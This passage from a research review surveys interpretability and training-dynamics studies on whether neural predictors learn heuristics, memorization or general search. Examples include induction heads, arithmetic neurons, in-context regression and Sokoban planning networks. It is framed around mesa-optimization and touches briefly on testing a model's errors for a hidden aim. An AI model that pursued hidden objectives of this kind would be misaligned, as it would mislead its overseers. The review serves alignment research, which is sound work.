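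### Averages before details

The oldest support for this view comes from image classifiers. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) describes networks that start out as essentially linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values, and become more complex as training continues.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, tested which features of the data a network relies on at each stage of training. They trained four copies of a network from the same starting weights. One copy learned from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, and the others learned from three imitations of it. For each class, the crudest imitation kept only the average image and the way pixels vary together. Image generators produced the other two, which were increasingly realistic. They tested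 all four networks on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps (weight updates), the network trained on the crudest imitation did as well as the one trained on real photographs. The networks trained on the other two imitations kept pace for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps, respectively.

Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in a single artificial neuron, which can only separate two classes with a straight boundary. Its boundary first followed the difference between the class averages, then adjusted to the spread of each class, and finally took account of subtler features. The neuron came to use more of the data's structure, though its function never became more complicated. The experiments therefore show which facts a network learns first, but not whether it applies them through rules or through search.

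In 2024, Belrose, Pope and colleagues reversed the design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They trained networks on real photographs and tested them on altered ones. In one test, they edited the pictures in one class, such as aeroplanes, so that their averages and pixel correlations matched those of another class, changing each picture as little as possible. A network that relies on those statistics should assign the edited aeroplanes to the other class. After 1,024 training steps, one type of network did so for over 40 per cent of the pictures, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. By the end of training, after 65,536 steps, the edits had much less effect. Early in training, some networks also classified artificial images with independently chosen pixels more accurately than real photographs.

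### From word frequencies to copying

The simplest statistics of text are the frequencies of single words and of short word sequences, called n-grams (a pair of words is a 2-gram, or bigram). Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies play the same mathematical role for text as averages and correlations do for images. They generated artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of its tokens or token pairs, and measured how well the Pythia language models predicted it at different points in training.

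Loss on the artificial texts fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The first fall is consistent with a network that has learned the frequencies and little else, and the rise with one that has begun to predict the patterns of real sentences. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, because by then the models predicted later tokens in each text better than earlier ones. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, in-context learning of the pair frequencies appeared only after step 8,000.

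Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) confirm the order in a larger study of saved checkpoints, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints from language models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to words in sentences that none of the models had seen, and tried to predict it from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. Early in training, when word frequency mattered most, these quantities explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variation in log-probability. The share then dropped, most of all in the largest models, but after the first few dozen steps (128 in the smallest model) it never fell below half.

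That last figure is weaker evidence for heuristics than it looks. A perfect predictor would also give higher probabilities, on average, to words and sequences that occur more often. Explaining half of the variation therefore doesn't mean that half of the network's computation consists of crude rules. It doesn't rule out search either, because a search that the network used for one word in a thousand would barely change the figure. The change over time is more informative. The network's output comes close to a weighted table of frequencies early in training, when the resemblance peaks. The largest models later move furthest from that table, and in the same period they begin to outperform smaller ones on standard tests.

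Michaelov and colleagues also trained three architectures on identical text. One was a modern recurrent network, a type that should learn search more easily. It went through the same phases as the transformer, and from step 80 on, the models' log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 across architectures and random starts. But the models were small and their runs ended after 4,000 steps and about 2 billion tokens, so the comparison covers only the beginning of training.

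Copying circuits also appear early. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. After a text has mentioned "Mrs Abernathy", for example, the head helps to predict "Abernathy" the next time "Mrs" appears. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of tokens a model processes before these heads form follows a simple formula:

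N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Here B is the number of sequences in each weight update and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Pythia uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 2 million tokens per step. For these values, the formula gives about 820 million tokens, or 390 steps. The fit held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. But the data mattered a great deal. Induction heads never formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, which seldom contain repeated pairs.

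An induction head is a general procedure, though it doesn't plan anything. Researchers test for it by showing the network a random sequence of tokens twice, which the network can't have memorized. So within the first 1 per cent of a training run like Pythia's, a network can already contain a method that works on arbitrary content. This is evidence against the crudest deflationary view, that an early network holds only rules about particular words.

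### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Arithmetic is a good test of the compression argument because addition has a short, exact algorithm. About half a million ordered pairs of whole numbers have a sum of at most 1,000. A table of those sums would take about 5 million bits, while column addition takes a few lines of code. If training strongly favoured short descriptions, a language model should learn something like column addition.

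Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models do arithmetic. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem. They counted a component as important if this changed the answer a lot. In Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the important components reproduced 96 per cent of the full model's performance. In the later layers, only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were necessary.

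Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to narrow rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain interval. Each rule that applies to 226 − 68 adds a little support for 158, and together they make it the most probable answer. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent. Accuracy stayed above zero partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

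They then followed the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, at intervals of 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually. At each checkpoint, an average of 79 per cent of the rules' contribution to accuracy came from neurons that still implemented the same rules at the end of training. Disabling 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so they found no sign of a separate algorithm that worked without those neurons. However, the analysis began 16 per cent of the way through the run, at the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, so it doesn't cover earlier training.

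The result shows more than that heuristics come first, because in arithmetic they were still there at the end of training. It is also direct evidence that a short algorithm can exist without gradient descent finding it. Vendrov's objection about computation would explain this, since a network can apply many narrow rules in parallel, whereas column addition carries digits from one step to the next. But the models were also handicapped by receiving each number up to some limit as a single token, so the digits of 226, for example, were not visible to them. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads digits separately might work differently.

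### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict almost perfectly without learning the law that produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of simulated planets orbiting 10 million different suns. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position in new solar systems.

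Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To test whether the transformer had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to output forces, then used software to find the formula that best fit its outputs. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics.

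Their networks for the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. After further training to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, a network often placed pieces wrongly but still got the set of legal next moves right. It had kept the information it needed to predict the next move but lost some other information about the board.

Stopping early can't explain the orbit result. The network went through a training set of 20 billion tokens 25 times, or about 4,600 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The study therefore provides little evidence about undertrained predictors in particular. It does show that a network can reach a very low prediction error without finding the underlying law, so we can't assume that more training would have replaced the heuristics with that law.

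In a 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. Before training, the network had no information about which intervals were close together in space, and even after training it had learned only a rough map. Without accurate positions, it could hardly compute distances or forces.

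Liu and colleagues built a simpler version with one planet per sun and exact coordinates, and added noise to the inputs so that the network learned to handle its own small errors. When the network received only the last two positions, they could read the gravitational force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When it received 100 positions, they could read the force less accurately (about 0.9), but they could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (about 0.998). The network also predicted more accurately with 100 positions than with two.

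This complicates the conclusion that a network that hasn't learned Newton's law has only a collection of heuristics. Fitting an ellipse to the positions so far and continuing along it is a compact method that works for any elliptical orbit. It also resembles the search over hypotheses that in-context learning can involve. Reading a quantity from a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it, and the original network may have relied on piecemeal rules. Even so, a researcher who tests for one general procedure can miss another that predicts better.

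### Grokking and the single pass

In some experiments, a general algorithm replaces memorization, but only very late in training. Suppose a small network learns addition on a clock with 100 hours, where 70 + 50 makes 20. There are 10,000 possible sums, and its developer trains it repeatedly on the same 3,000. It soon gets all 3,000 right but does no better than chance on the others. Much later, without new data, its accuracy on the other 7,000 climbs to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. As Nikankin and colleagues note, studies of small specialised networks have found real algorithms for this clock arithmetic, though it is unclear whether the finding extends to large general-purpose models.

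The usual explanation is that two circuits compete inside the network, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Once the network has memorized the 3,000 sums, its training loss is close to zero and hardly pushes it towards the generalizing circuit. But weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, continues to act. The memorizing circuit has to store every sum separately, while the generalizing circuit can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights overall, so weight decay slowly shifts the network towards generalizing.

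Much of the delay in grokking comes from repeating the training data, so grokking doesn't show that a developer with a limited budget would never see the general procedure. When a network trains on a single pass over varied text, memorizing one batch does little to lower its loss on the next, so a general method can lower the loss as soon as it partly works. Weight decay doesn't have to remove a perfect table of memorized answers first. Large training runs do repeat some text, such as famous quotations and common sums, and a network could still memorize that text first.

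Small datasets can also have the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to predict points on simple waves. With only 10,000 training tokens, the network's internal map of positions improved at first, then got worse as the network overfitted. With a million tokens and a coarse set of intervals, the overfitting almost disappeared. When a network learns general structure during training on a small, repeated dataset is therefore a poor guide to when it would do so on a large, varied one.

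A single pass removes only one cause of delay, and a search whose parts are useless until they work together would still be hard to learn. A sudden jump in accuracy is also a poor guide to when a procedure began to form. In a run that Aoyama and colleagues use as an illustration, the correct token was rising in the network's ranking of candidates before it reached first place, so a measure that counted only correct answers would have put the change too late.

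### How early is early?

There is strong evidence that predictors learn heuristics first, but these early stages pass quickly. The table compares the milestones in Pythia's training on a single scale, at about 2 million tokens per step. The figure for induction heads comes from the formula above.

| Milestone | Step | Tokens processed | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First low point in loss on artificial n-gram text | 64–256 | 0.1–0.5 billion | 0.04–0.2% |
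| Induction heads form | about 390 | 0.8 billion | 0.3% |
| Loss on artificial text starts to fall again | about 1,000 | 2 billion | 0.7% |
| Largest model learns pair frequencies in context | after 8,000 | over 16 billion | over 5.6% |
| First checkpoint with good arithmetic (6.9B model) | 23,000 | 46 billion | 16% |
| End of training | 143,000 | 286 billion | 100% |

Chinchilla processed 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as in Pythia's whole run and about 2,800 times as many as a Pythia model had processed when it most resembled a frequency table. Its loss still finished about 0.16 nats per token above the estimated floor. "Undertrained" can therefore describe either a predictor at step 200 that has barely started or a large commercial model that passed the early stages long ago but would still improve with a longer run.

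A predictor of the first kind probably is just a collection of crude heuristics, since its output is so close to simple frequencies that it is unlikely to contain a capable planner. For a predictor of the second kind, the order of learning shows only that any search would develop after the simplest heuristics, and a large training budget leaves plenty of time for that. The arithmetic result is more relevant because it shows narrow rules persisting to the end of a long training run. But it covers only one skill, which the network performs in a single pass, and search would help little there. None of these studies tested for search in tasks where simple rules fail.

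Some parts of a large model may also be at an earlier stage of training than others. If a subject makes up one token in 100,000, Chinchilla was trained on about 14 million tokens of it, fewer than the formula requires for induction heads to form in most training set-ups. General methods may carry over from more common subjects, but the model has to learn facts specific to the rare subject from those 14 million tokens. The model's errors on that subject are likely to include a lot of the ordinary blur that the deflationary view describes.

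### Heuristics shaped by optimization

A network may also fall between a clean search and a collection of unrelated rules. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for alignment researchers, compares such a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move. The grandmaster can't work through a tree of possible moves in that time and relies on instinct. But years of play, including many slow calculations, shaped that instinct, so the move is often the one a search would have found.

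Much like Vendrov, the essay mainly argues that a network does better to fill its layers with good heuristics than with the steps of a tree search. But those heuristics can include pieces of search. Attention, which a transformer uses to select relevant information from its input, can narrow a large set of options, and later layers can evaluate those that remain. On this account, internal optimization comes in degrees and grows with capability, so there may be no training step at which search begins. The essay also points out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero still plays very well when its tree search is switched off.

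This position makes testable predictions. In the knapsack problem, the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Programmers often solve it exactly by working up from smaller weight limits. The essay predicts that a trained network would use heuristics that only partly resemble this method. It also predicts that a general language model would use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could handle both. The arithmetic study offers a loose parallel, since roughly 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. But the rest were shared with at least one other operation, and arithmetic isn't a search problem.

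Readers of the essay challenged its reasoning about space in the network. One argued that a network that can do many things at once might have room for a copy of a general search step in every layer, especially if that step helped with many tasks. That reader also expected a sufficiently deep network to learn the exact knapsack method. The reply conceded that finding this would change the assessment considerably. Another reader agreed that tree search was unlikely but still expected general problem-solving circuits that many parts of the network could use, which is close to Wentworth's position.

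If the intermediate position is right, a predictor's errors could have a direction even when it isn't running a search. The grandmaster's instinctive moves tend towards winning because winning shaped the instinct. Training on log loss selects a predictor's heuristics for accuracy on the training data, so any direction they inherit should mostly be towards accurate answers. Human text could add other directions, since a network can learn the typical results of people's planning without doing any planning itself. But such instincts depend on familiar situations. If someone changed how the pieces move, a grandmaster's one-second moves would get much worse, while a player with time to calculate could adapt. A tendency that exists only in heuristics should likewise weaken on unfamiliar queries, where a working search could still pursue its objective.

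## Can a general procedure appear early and later be replaced?

Researchers can write down the ideal predictor for small regression problems, though not for human text. This lets them follow transformers through training on these problems and check which known method the outputs match at each stage. Some transformers first approximate a short method that works on any problem of the kind, then move to a longer method that fits only the problems in their training data. The longer method is the ideal predictor for that data, because it is the exact Bayesian posterior, so in these cases the general procedure appears before training converges and is later replaced.

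### One problem with two exact answers

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of 16 (x, y) pairs. In each pair, x is a list of eight random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight coefficients, written w, define the task and stay the same throughout a sequence. The network predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Doing this well requires in-context learning, because the network has to work out the task from those pairs.

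Before training, the researchers generated a pool of M tasks, drawing each coefficient from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every training sequence used a task from this pool with new values of x and new noise, so the M tasks recurred throughout training but no sequence was repeated. The training loss was squared error, which equals log loss up to a constant factor and an added constant when the forecaster's uncertainty is a bell curve of fixed width. The best possible output is the posterior mean.

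The posterior depends on which tasks can occur. If any task can, with coefficients that follow the normal distribution, the best estimate of w is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the earlier values of x, y lists the corresponding values, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is ordinary linear regression with the coefficients pulled towards zero, which matters most when there are few pairs to fit.

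If only the M tasks in the pool can occur, the best estimate is a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp[−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²]

The memorizing predictor gives hardly any weight to a task that fits the earlier pairs badly. It is called memorizing because a network can compute it only by storing the pool of tasks in some form. A pool of 32,768 tasks has 262,144 coefficients, while ridge regression doesn't need to store any. For any finite pool, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible expected training loss.

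The two answers can be far apart even with one coefficient. Suppose the pool contains only the tasks w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the network has been given a single pair, x = 1 and y = 0.5. Ridge regression estimates w as 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4. For the memorizing predictor, w = 1 gives an error of 0.5 and w = −1 gives an error of 1.5, so their weights are proportional to e^−0.5 and e^−4.5, or 98.2 and 1.8 per cent. Its estimate is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964.

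The table compares the two methods on this case. The errors are for the next prediction at x = 1 and exclude the noise, which adds 0.25 to any predictor's error.

| | Ridge regression | Memorizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of w after one pair | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Expected squared error if the task comes from the pool | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Expected squared error if any task can occur | 0.20 | 0.52 |
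| Estimate after 16 pairs with x = 1 and an average y of 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The last row shows why the memorizing predictor fails on new tasks. Sixteen pairs are strong evidence that the coefficient is near 0.5, and ridge regression converges to that value. The memorizing predictor can only choose between 1 and −1, so more evidence makes it settle on the wrong value.

### The number of tasks decides the outcome

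Raventós and colleagues trained their main transformer, which had eight layers, for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each. With pools of up to about 64 tasks, it matched the memorizing predictor, doing as well as possible on tasks from the pool and badly on new ones. With larger pools, its predictions on new tasks moved towards ridge regression, and its loss on the pool's own tasks was higher than the memorizing predictor's.

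Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had failed to memorize the tasks simply because it hadn't seen each one often enough. They trained it on two to four times as many sequences without adding any tasks. For pools of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training moved its predictions away from ridge regression and towards the memorizing predictor. For pools of 32,768 tasks or more, it moved them closer to ridge regression, although memorizing would have reduced the training loss. The researchers call the pool size at which the direction changes the task-diversity threshold. Even the original run contained about 3,900 sequences for each of 32,768 tasks, so the network had seen plenty of examples of each.

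Another possibility is that the transformer was memorizing, but imprecisely. To test this, the researchers replaced each task in the memorizing predictor with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified predictor.

The threshold depends on the network as well as the problem. A smaller transformer with four layers had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay lowered the threshold too, but made the predictions less accurate. Doubling the number of coefficients from 8 to 16, and again to 32, roughly doubled the threshold each time. The threshold therefore grew more slowly than the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities, which grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

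### Passing through ridge regression

A network that ends up memorizing may first come close to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues saw this in their smaller transformer, whose distance from ridge regression fell and then rose during training. The number of steps it took to get closest grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks nearly doubled it.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied this detour in more detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, using the same eight coefficients and 16 pairs but a noise variance of 0.125. If any task can occur, the best prediction before the first pair is zero, with an expected squared error of 8.125. The noise alone contributes 0.125, so no predictor can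 get below that on average. At each checkpoint, Carroll and colleagues measured the error on tasks from outside the pool, which is lowest when the network is most like ridge regression.

| Tasks in the pool | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Share of the run | Method at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 0.03% | Memorizing |
| 16 | 2,570 | 1.7% | Memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | 6.1% | Memorizing |
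| 128 | 14,700 | 9.8% | Memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | 20% | In between |
| 512 | 34,400 | 23% | Ridge regression |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | 97% | Ridge regression |

With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards ridge regression's and then rose to the memorizing predictor's. With four tasks the network went almost straight to memorizing, and with 362 or more it stayed close to ridge regression. This threshold is far below the one Raventós and colleagues found, but the two networks differ in depth and width, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable. The learning rate rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps, so a step early in the run changed the weights less than a later one.

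Carroll and colleagues found the same detour without using either formula. They looked for the main ways the outputs of all their networks varied over training, and one of the two largest matched the difference between ridge regression and memorizing. They warn that this kind of analysis can produce curved paths even from random drift, and they rely on it only because the error on new tasks shows the same turn. Ridge regression and memorizing differed most on the first few pairs of a sequence. After that, the pairs usually identify the task well enough for both to give similar answers.

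The effect also occurs outside regression. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images and a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each of the 1,600 characters kept its label throughout training, so the network could also memorize the labels.

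To see which it did, Singh and colleagues tested it on inputs with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works. Over a run of up to 50 million steps, accuracy on this test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. Stephanie Chan and colleagues had used the same set-up but stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the peak, and saw no decline.

Copying could have solved all of these training problems, so memorization wasn't obviously necessary. A specialized method can therefore replace a general one without having a large advantage. Singh and colleagues found early evidence that the parts of the network responsible for each method compete. Penalizing large weights also seemed to stop the general method's decline. In grokking, the change runs in the opposite direction, and the same kind of penalty helps a general method replace a memorized one.

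### A trade-off between fit and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why gradient descent reaches ridge regression before memorization, even though memorization gives the lowest training loss. The explanation relies on the sum of length and loss used earlier to distinguish search from a table of answers. The memorizing predictor is longer than ridge regression because it includes the whole pool. This extra length is fixed, so it matters most early in training. The memorizing predictor's advantage in loss grows with every new sequence and eventually outweighs the extra length.

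Wurgaft and colleagues treat the transformer's output as a blend of the two predictors. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorizing are

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is the amount by which ridge regression's average training loss exceeds the memorizing predictor's. ΔK is the penalty for the memorizing predictor's extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The exponent 1 − α accounts for networks learning less from later data than from earlier data, whereas an ideal learner would count every step equally. The memorizing predictor's share of the blend is 1/(1 + e^−η).

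Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, ΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 10. After 2,500 steps, η is −5 and more than 99 per cent of the blend is ridge regression. The two shares are equal after 10,000 steps, and after 22,500 steps the memorizing predictor makes up more than 99 per cent. Now suppose a larger pool of tasks doubles ΔK, because the memorizing predictor is longer, and halves ΔL, because its answers are closer to ridge regression's. The shares then become equal after 160,000 steps instead of 10,000.

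The formula therefore predicts that the time to the halfway point grows faster than the number of tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in a simpler problem about drawing balls from urns. Raventós and colleagues found that the time at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew more slowly than the number of tasks. These results are compatible because the closest approach marks the start of the change, while the halfway point is its middle. If both hold for the same network, a larger pool of tasks lengthens the period in which the general method dominates.

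The formula has three adjustable constants: α, γ and one inside ΔK that sets how heavily a transformer penalizes length. When these were fitted to part of the data, the formula explained an average of 97 per cent of the variation in the transformers' regression predictions. But it takes the two exact predictors as given, so it only has to predict the proportions in which they are blended. It describes the network's outputs rather than its weights, so a good fit doesn't show that the network contains two separate procedures. It also leaves out the very start of training, when a network may do little more than predict an average.

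When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the network's layers, the penalty on complexity fell and the network memorized more. A large network may therefore switch from the general method to memorization sooner than a small one trained on the same tasks.

### Counting the weights near each solution

Carroll and colleagues also explain the detour as a trade-off, but they measure complexity by volume in weight space rather than program length. Their account comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same output.

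The local learning coefficient, λ, describes the region of weight settings near a network's solution where the loss is higher by no more than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Making ε ten times smaller makes the volume about 100 times smaller if λ is 2, and about 10,000 times smaller if λ is 4. When λ is low, many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, so the solution is simple in the sense that few weights need precise values.

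Now imagine a Bayesian who starts with a prior over all the weights and updates on n samples. Weights whose average loss is more than about 1/n above the solution's soon become very improbable, so the volume that still counts is roughly n^−λ. Taking the negative logarithm gives λ ln n, and the loss on the samples adds nL, where L is the average loss. The Bayesian therefore favours the solution with the smaller value of

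nL + λ ln n

Suppose the memorizing solution's λ is 30 higher than ridge regression's and its average loss is 0.01 nats lower. The Bayesian favours ridge regression until n reaches about 31,000. If a larger pool raises the difference in λ to 60 and halves the difference in loss, the switch to memorizing happens at about 142,000.

The theory also predicts no detour through ridge regression when there are very few tasks, because the memorizing solution should then be both simpler and more accurate. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for their finished networks, and the results fit this prediction. For networks that memorized, λ rose with the size of the pool and passed the value for ridge regression at about the pool size where the detour first appeared. But λ stopped rising above 32 tasks, possibly because those networks only partly matched the memorizing predictor.

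The theory predicts that every network will eventually memorize its pool, because n eventually outgrows ln n, but networks trained on large pools, above the threshold, stayed close to ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may be too small to memorize the pool, may need more training, or may lose the ability to change as training goes on. Gradient descent may also behave differently from a Bayesian learner.

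The evidence on longer training conflicts. Raventós and colleagues extended their small transformer's training to 2 million steps, and the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their networks drifted slowly towards memorizing even with many tasks, and they dispute the earlier claim that more training only brings such a network closer to ridge regression. If they are right, the threshold partly depends on when training stopped.

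### A general method or an unfinished exact one?

Both explanations assume that two distinct solutions compete. Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that this assumption may be unnecessary, because a network that has learned only the simplest parts of the memorizing predictor approximately computes ridge regression.

The case with two tasks shows how this can happen. If x is always 1 and the network has seen one pair, ridge regression's estimate is 0.8y, a straight line. The memorizing predictor's estimate is tanh(4y), an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 and −1. The straight line that best fits this curve over the training data is also 0.8y, because the pool has the same mean and variance as the normal distribution that ridge regression assumes. A network that trains on the two tasks and has so far learned only the best straight-line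 fit will therefore compute ridge regression, even though nothing in its training rewards accuracy on other tasks.

Turnbull and Simon worked this out for kernel machines, which learn only how to weight a fixed set of features. These models learn simple polynomial terms before complicated ones. They first predict from the average task. Next they learn a term that multiplies an earlier x, its y and the new x, which brings them close to ridge regression. Higher-degree terms then move the predictions towards particular tasks in the pool. In a related network with fixed random features, the error on new tasks fell as the network learned the second kind of term, over roughly 100,000 to a million samples, and rose again after about 10 million. This network can't build new internal features, so a circuit that forms during training can't explain why the error fell and then rose.

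If memorizing in transformers also depends on the higher-order statistics of the pool, as the account implies, then removing those statistics should delay it even when the number of tasks stays the same. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on several pools of 256 tasks each. The pools had the same mean and variance and differed mainly in kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic that reflects how common extreme values are. The transformer with an ordinary random pool memorized first. The one whose pool had 30 per cent of the usual excess kurtosis memorized later, and the one whose pool had no excess kurtosis stayed close to ridge regression for the whole run.

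Counting bits alone would not predict this, because all the pools contain the same number of tasks and take roughly the same length to list. The fit-complexity formula also depends on the difference in loss, but Turnbull and Simon judge that the pools' memorizing predictors differ too little in loss to explain the delays. The order of learning matches that in the image experiments described earlier.

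On this view, an early general method is a sign of underfitting, which supports the deflationary account of half-trained predictors. The view also weakens the analogy with search. Ridge regression is a good approximation that a network can reach by adding simple terms one at a time, each of which lowers the loss. There may be no approximation to a planner that a network can build up in this way.

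### What stopping early preserves

Stopping the 64-task run at step 9,200 would give a predictor close to ridge regression, while stopping at step 150,000 would give a memorizing one. The training loss falls throughout, so only a test on tasks from outside the pool reveals the change. The early predictor is better for new tasks, and the later one is better for tasks from the pool.

So a network can learn a compact general procedure before it reaches the exact posterior, as the compression argument requires. But the regression problem is unusually favourable to that argument, because the only serious alternative to ridge regression is a table of tasks. Regression has no collection of simple rules like those learned for arithmetic instead of a general procedure.

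Ridge regression also has a criterion of its own. It chooses the coefficients that minimize

Σⱼ(yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + σ²|w|²

where |w|² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Everything in this expression concerns the pairs already in the context or the size of the coefficients. The effects of a prediction on the world don't enter into it, so a network that computes ridge regression is not pursuing an outcome.

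Ridge regression's errors are still consistently biased toward zero. In the case with two tasks and one pair at x = 1, its estimate averages 0.8 when the true coefficient is 1 and −0.8 when it is −1. This happens because its prior is broader than the training distribution, but someone who saw only the outputs might suspect a preference for small numbers. Consistent bias is therefore weak evidence of a hidden aim, and a researcher would also have to check whether the errors change with the consequences of the answer.

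### From regression to text

None of these transformers learned from ordinary text, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a task in a large collection of text, or how to measure its diversity. Singh and colleagues came closest by replacing the drawings with the vectors that the LLaMA language models use to represent tokens, grouped into 3,200 classes of five. In-context learning faded wherever it emerged, and sooner than with the drawings. But the network was still small, and the labels were still artificial. Carroll and colleagues list language modelling among the settings where others have seen temporary structures form, citing 2024 work by Hoogland and colleagues.

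Text has some properties that should make general methods last. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning faded more slowly when there were more classes. It also peaked much later and then faded slowly when a few classes were common and many were rare, as with words, but it never appeared when the imbalance was extreme. The fit-complexity formula also suggests that general methods could last, since the time to the halfway point grows without limit as the two predictors' answers become more alike. On the other hand, the penalty for complexity seems to be smaller in large networks, and developers often train small language models for far longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends, to reduce the cost of running them. Singh and colleagues warn that such models could lose abilities they had earlier in training.

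The change can happen at different times for different subjects. Carroll and colleagues describe a model, proposed by Bryan Chan and colleagues in 2024, in which learning from the context is at first more accurate for rare classes. Once the network has seen enough examples of a class, what it has stored about that class becomes more accurate and takes over. If large language models behave this way, memorized answers would replace a general method first on common subjects and last on rare ones.

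## Has search been found inside trained networks, and when does it arise?

A transformer whose answers match ridge regression could be computing them in many ways. To find out whether a network searches, researchers have to examine and alter its internal activity. They have done this with small transformers that predict number sequences, a strong chess network, and networks that play a box-pushing puzzle. All of them contain more than a list of stored answers. But only the puzzle networks clearly make candidates compete, and their developers trained them with rewards rather than prediction.

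### What would count as evidence?

Suppose a researcher suspects that a network chooses between two routes by comparing their lengths. Some of the network's activity should then represent the routes, and some their lengths. Raising the represented length of route A should make the network switch to route B, and erasing the representation of route B should make it pick A even when B is shorter. A network that always picks the motorway might give the same answers on most maps, but it would not respond the same way to these interventions.

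In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish search from a plan, which is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can read the plan from the network's activity and changing that activity changes the plan to match. A plan inside a network is not by itself evidence of search, since someone who takes the same route to work every day has a plan without having searched for one that morning.

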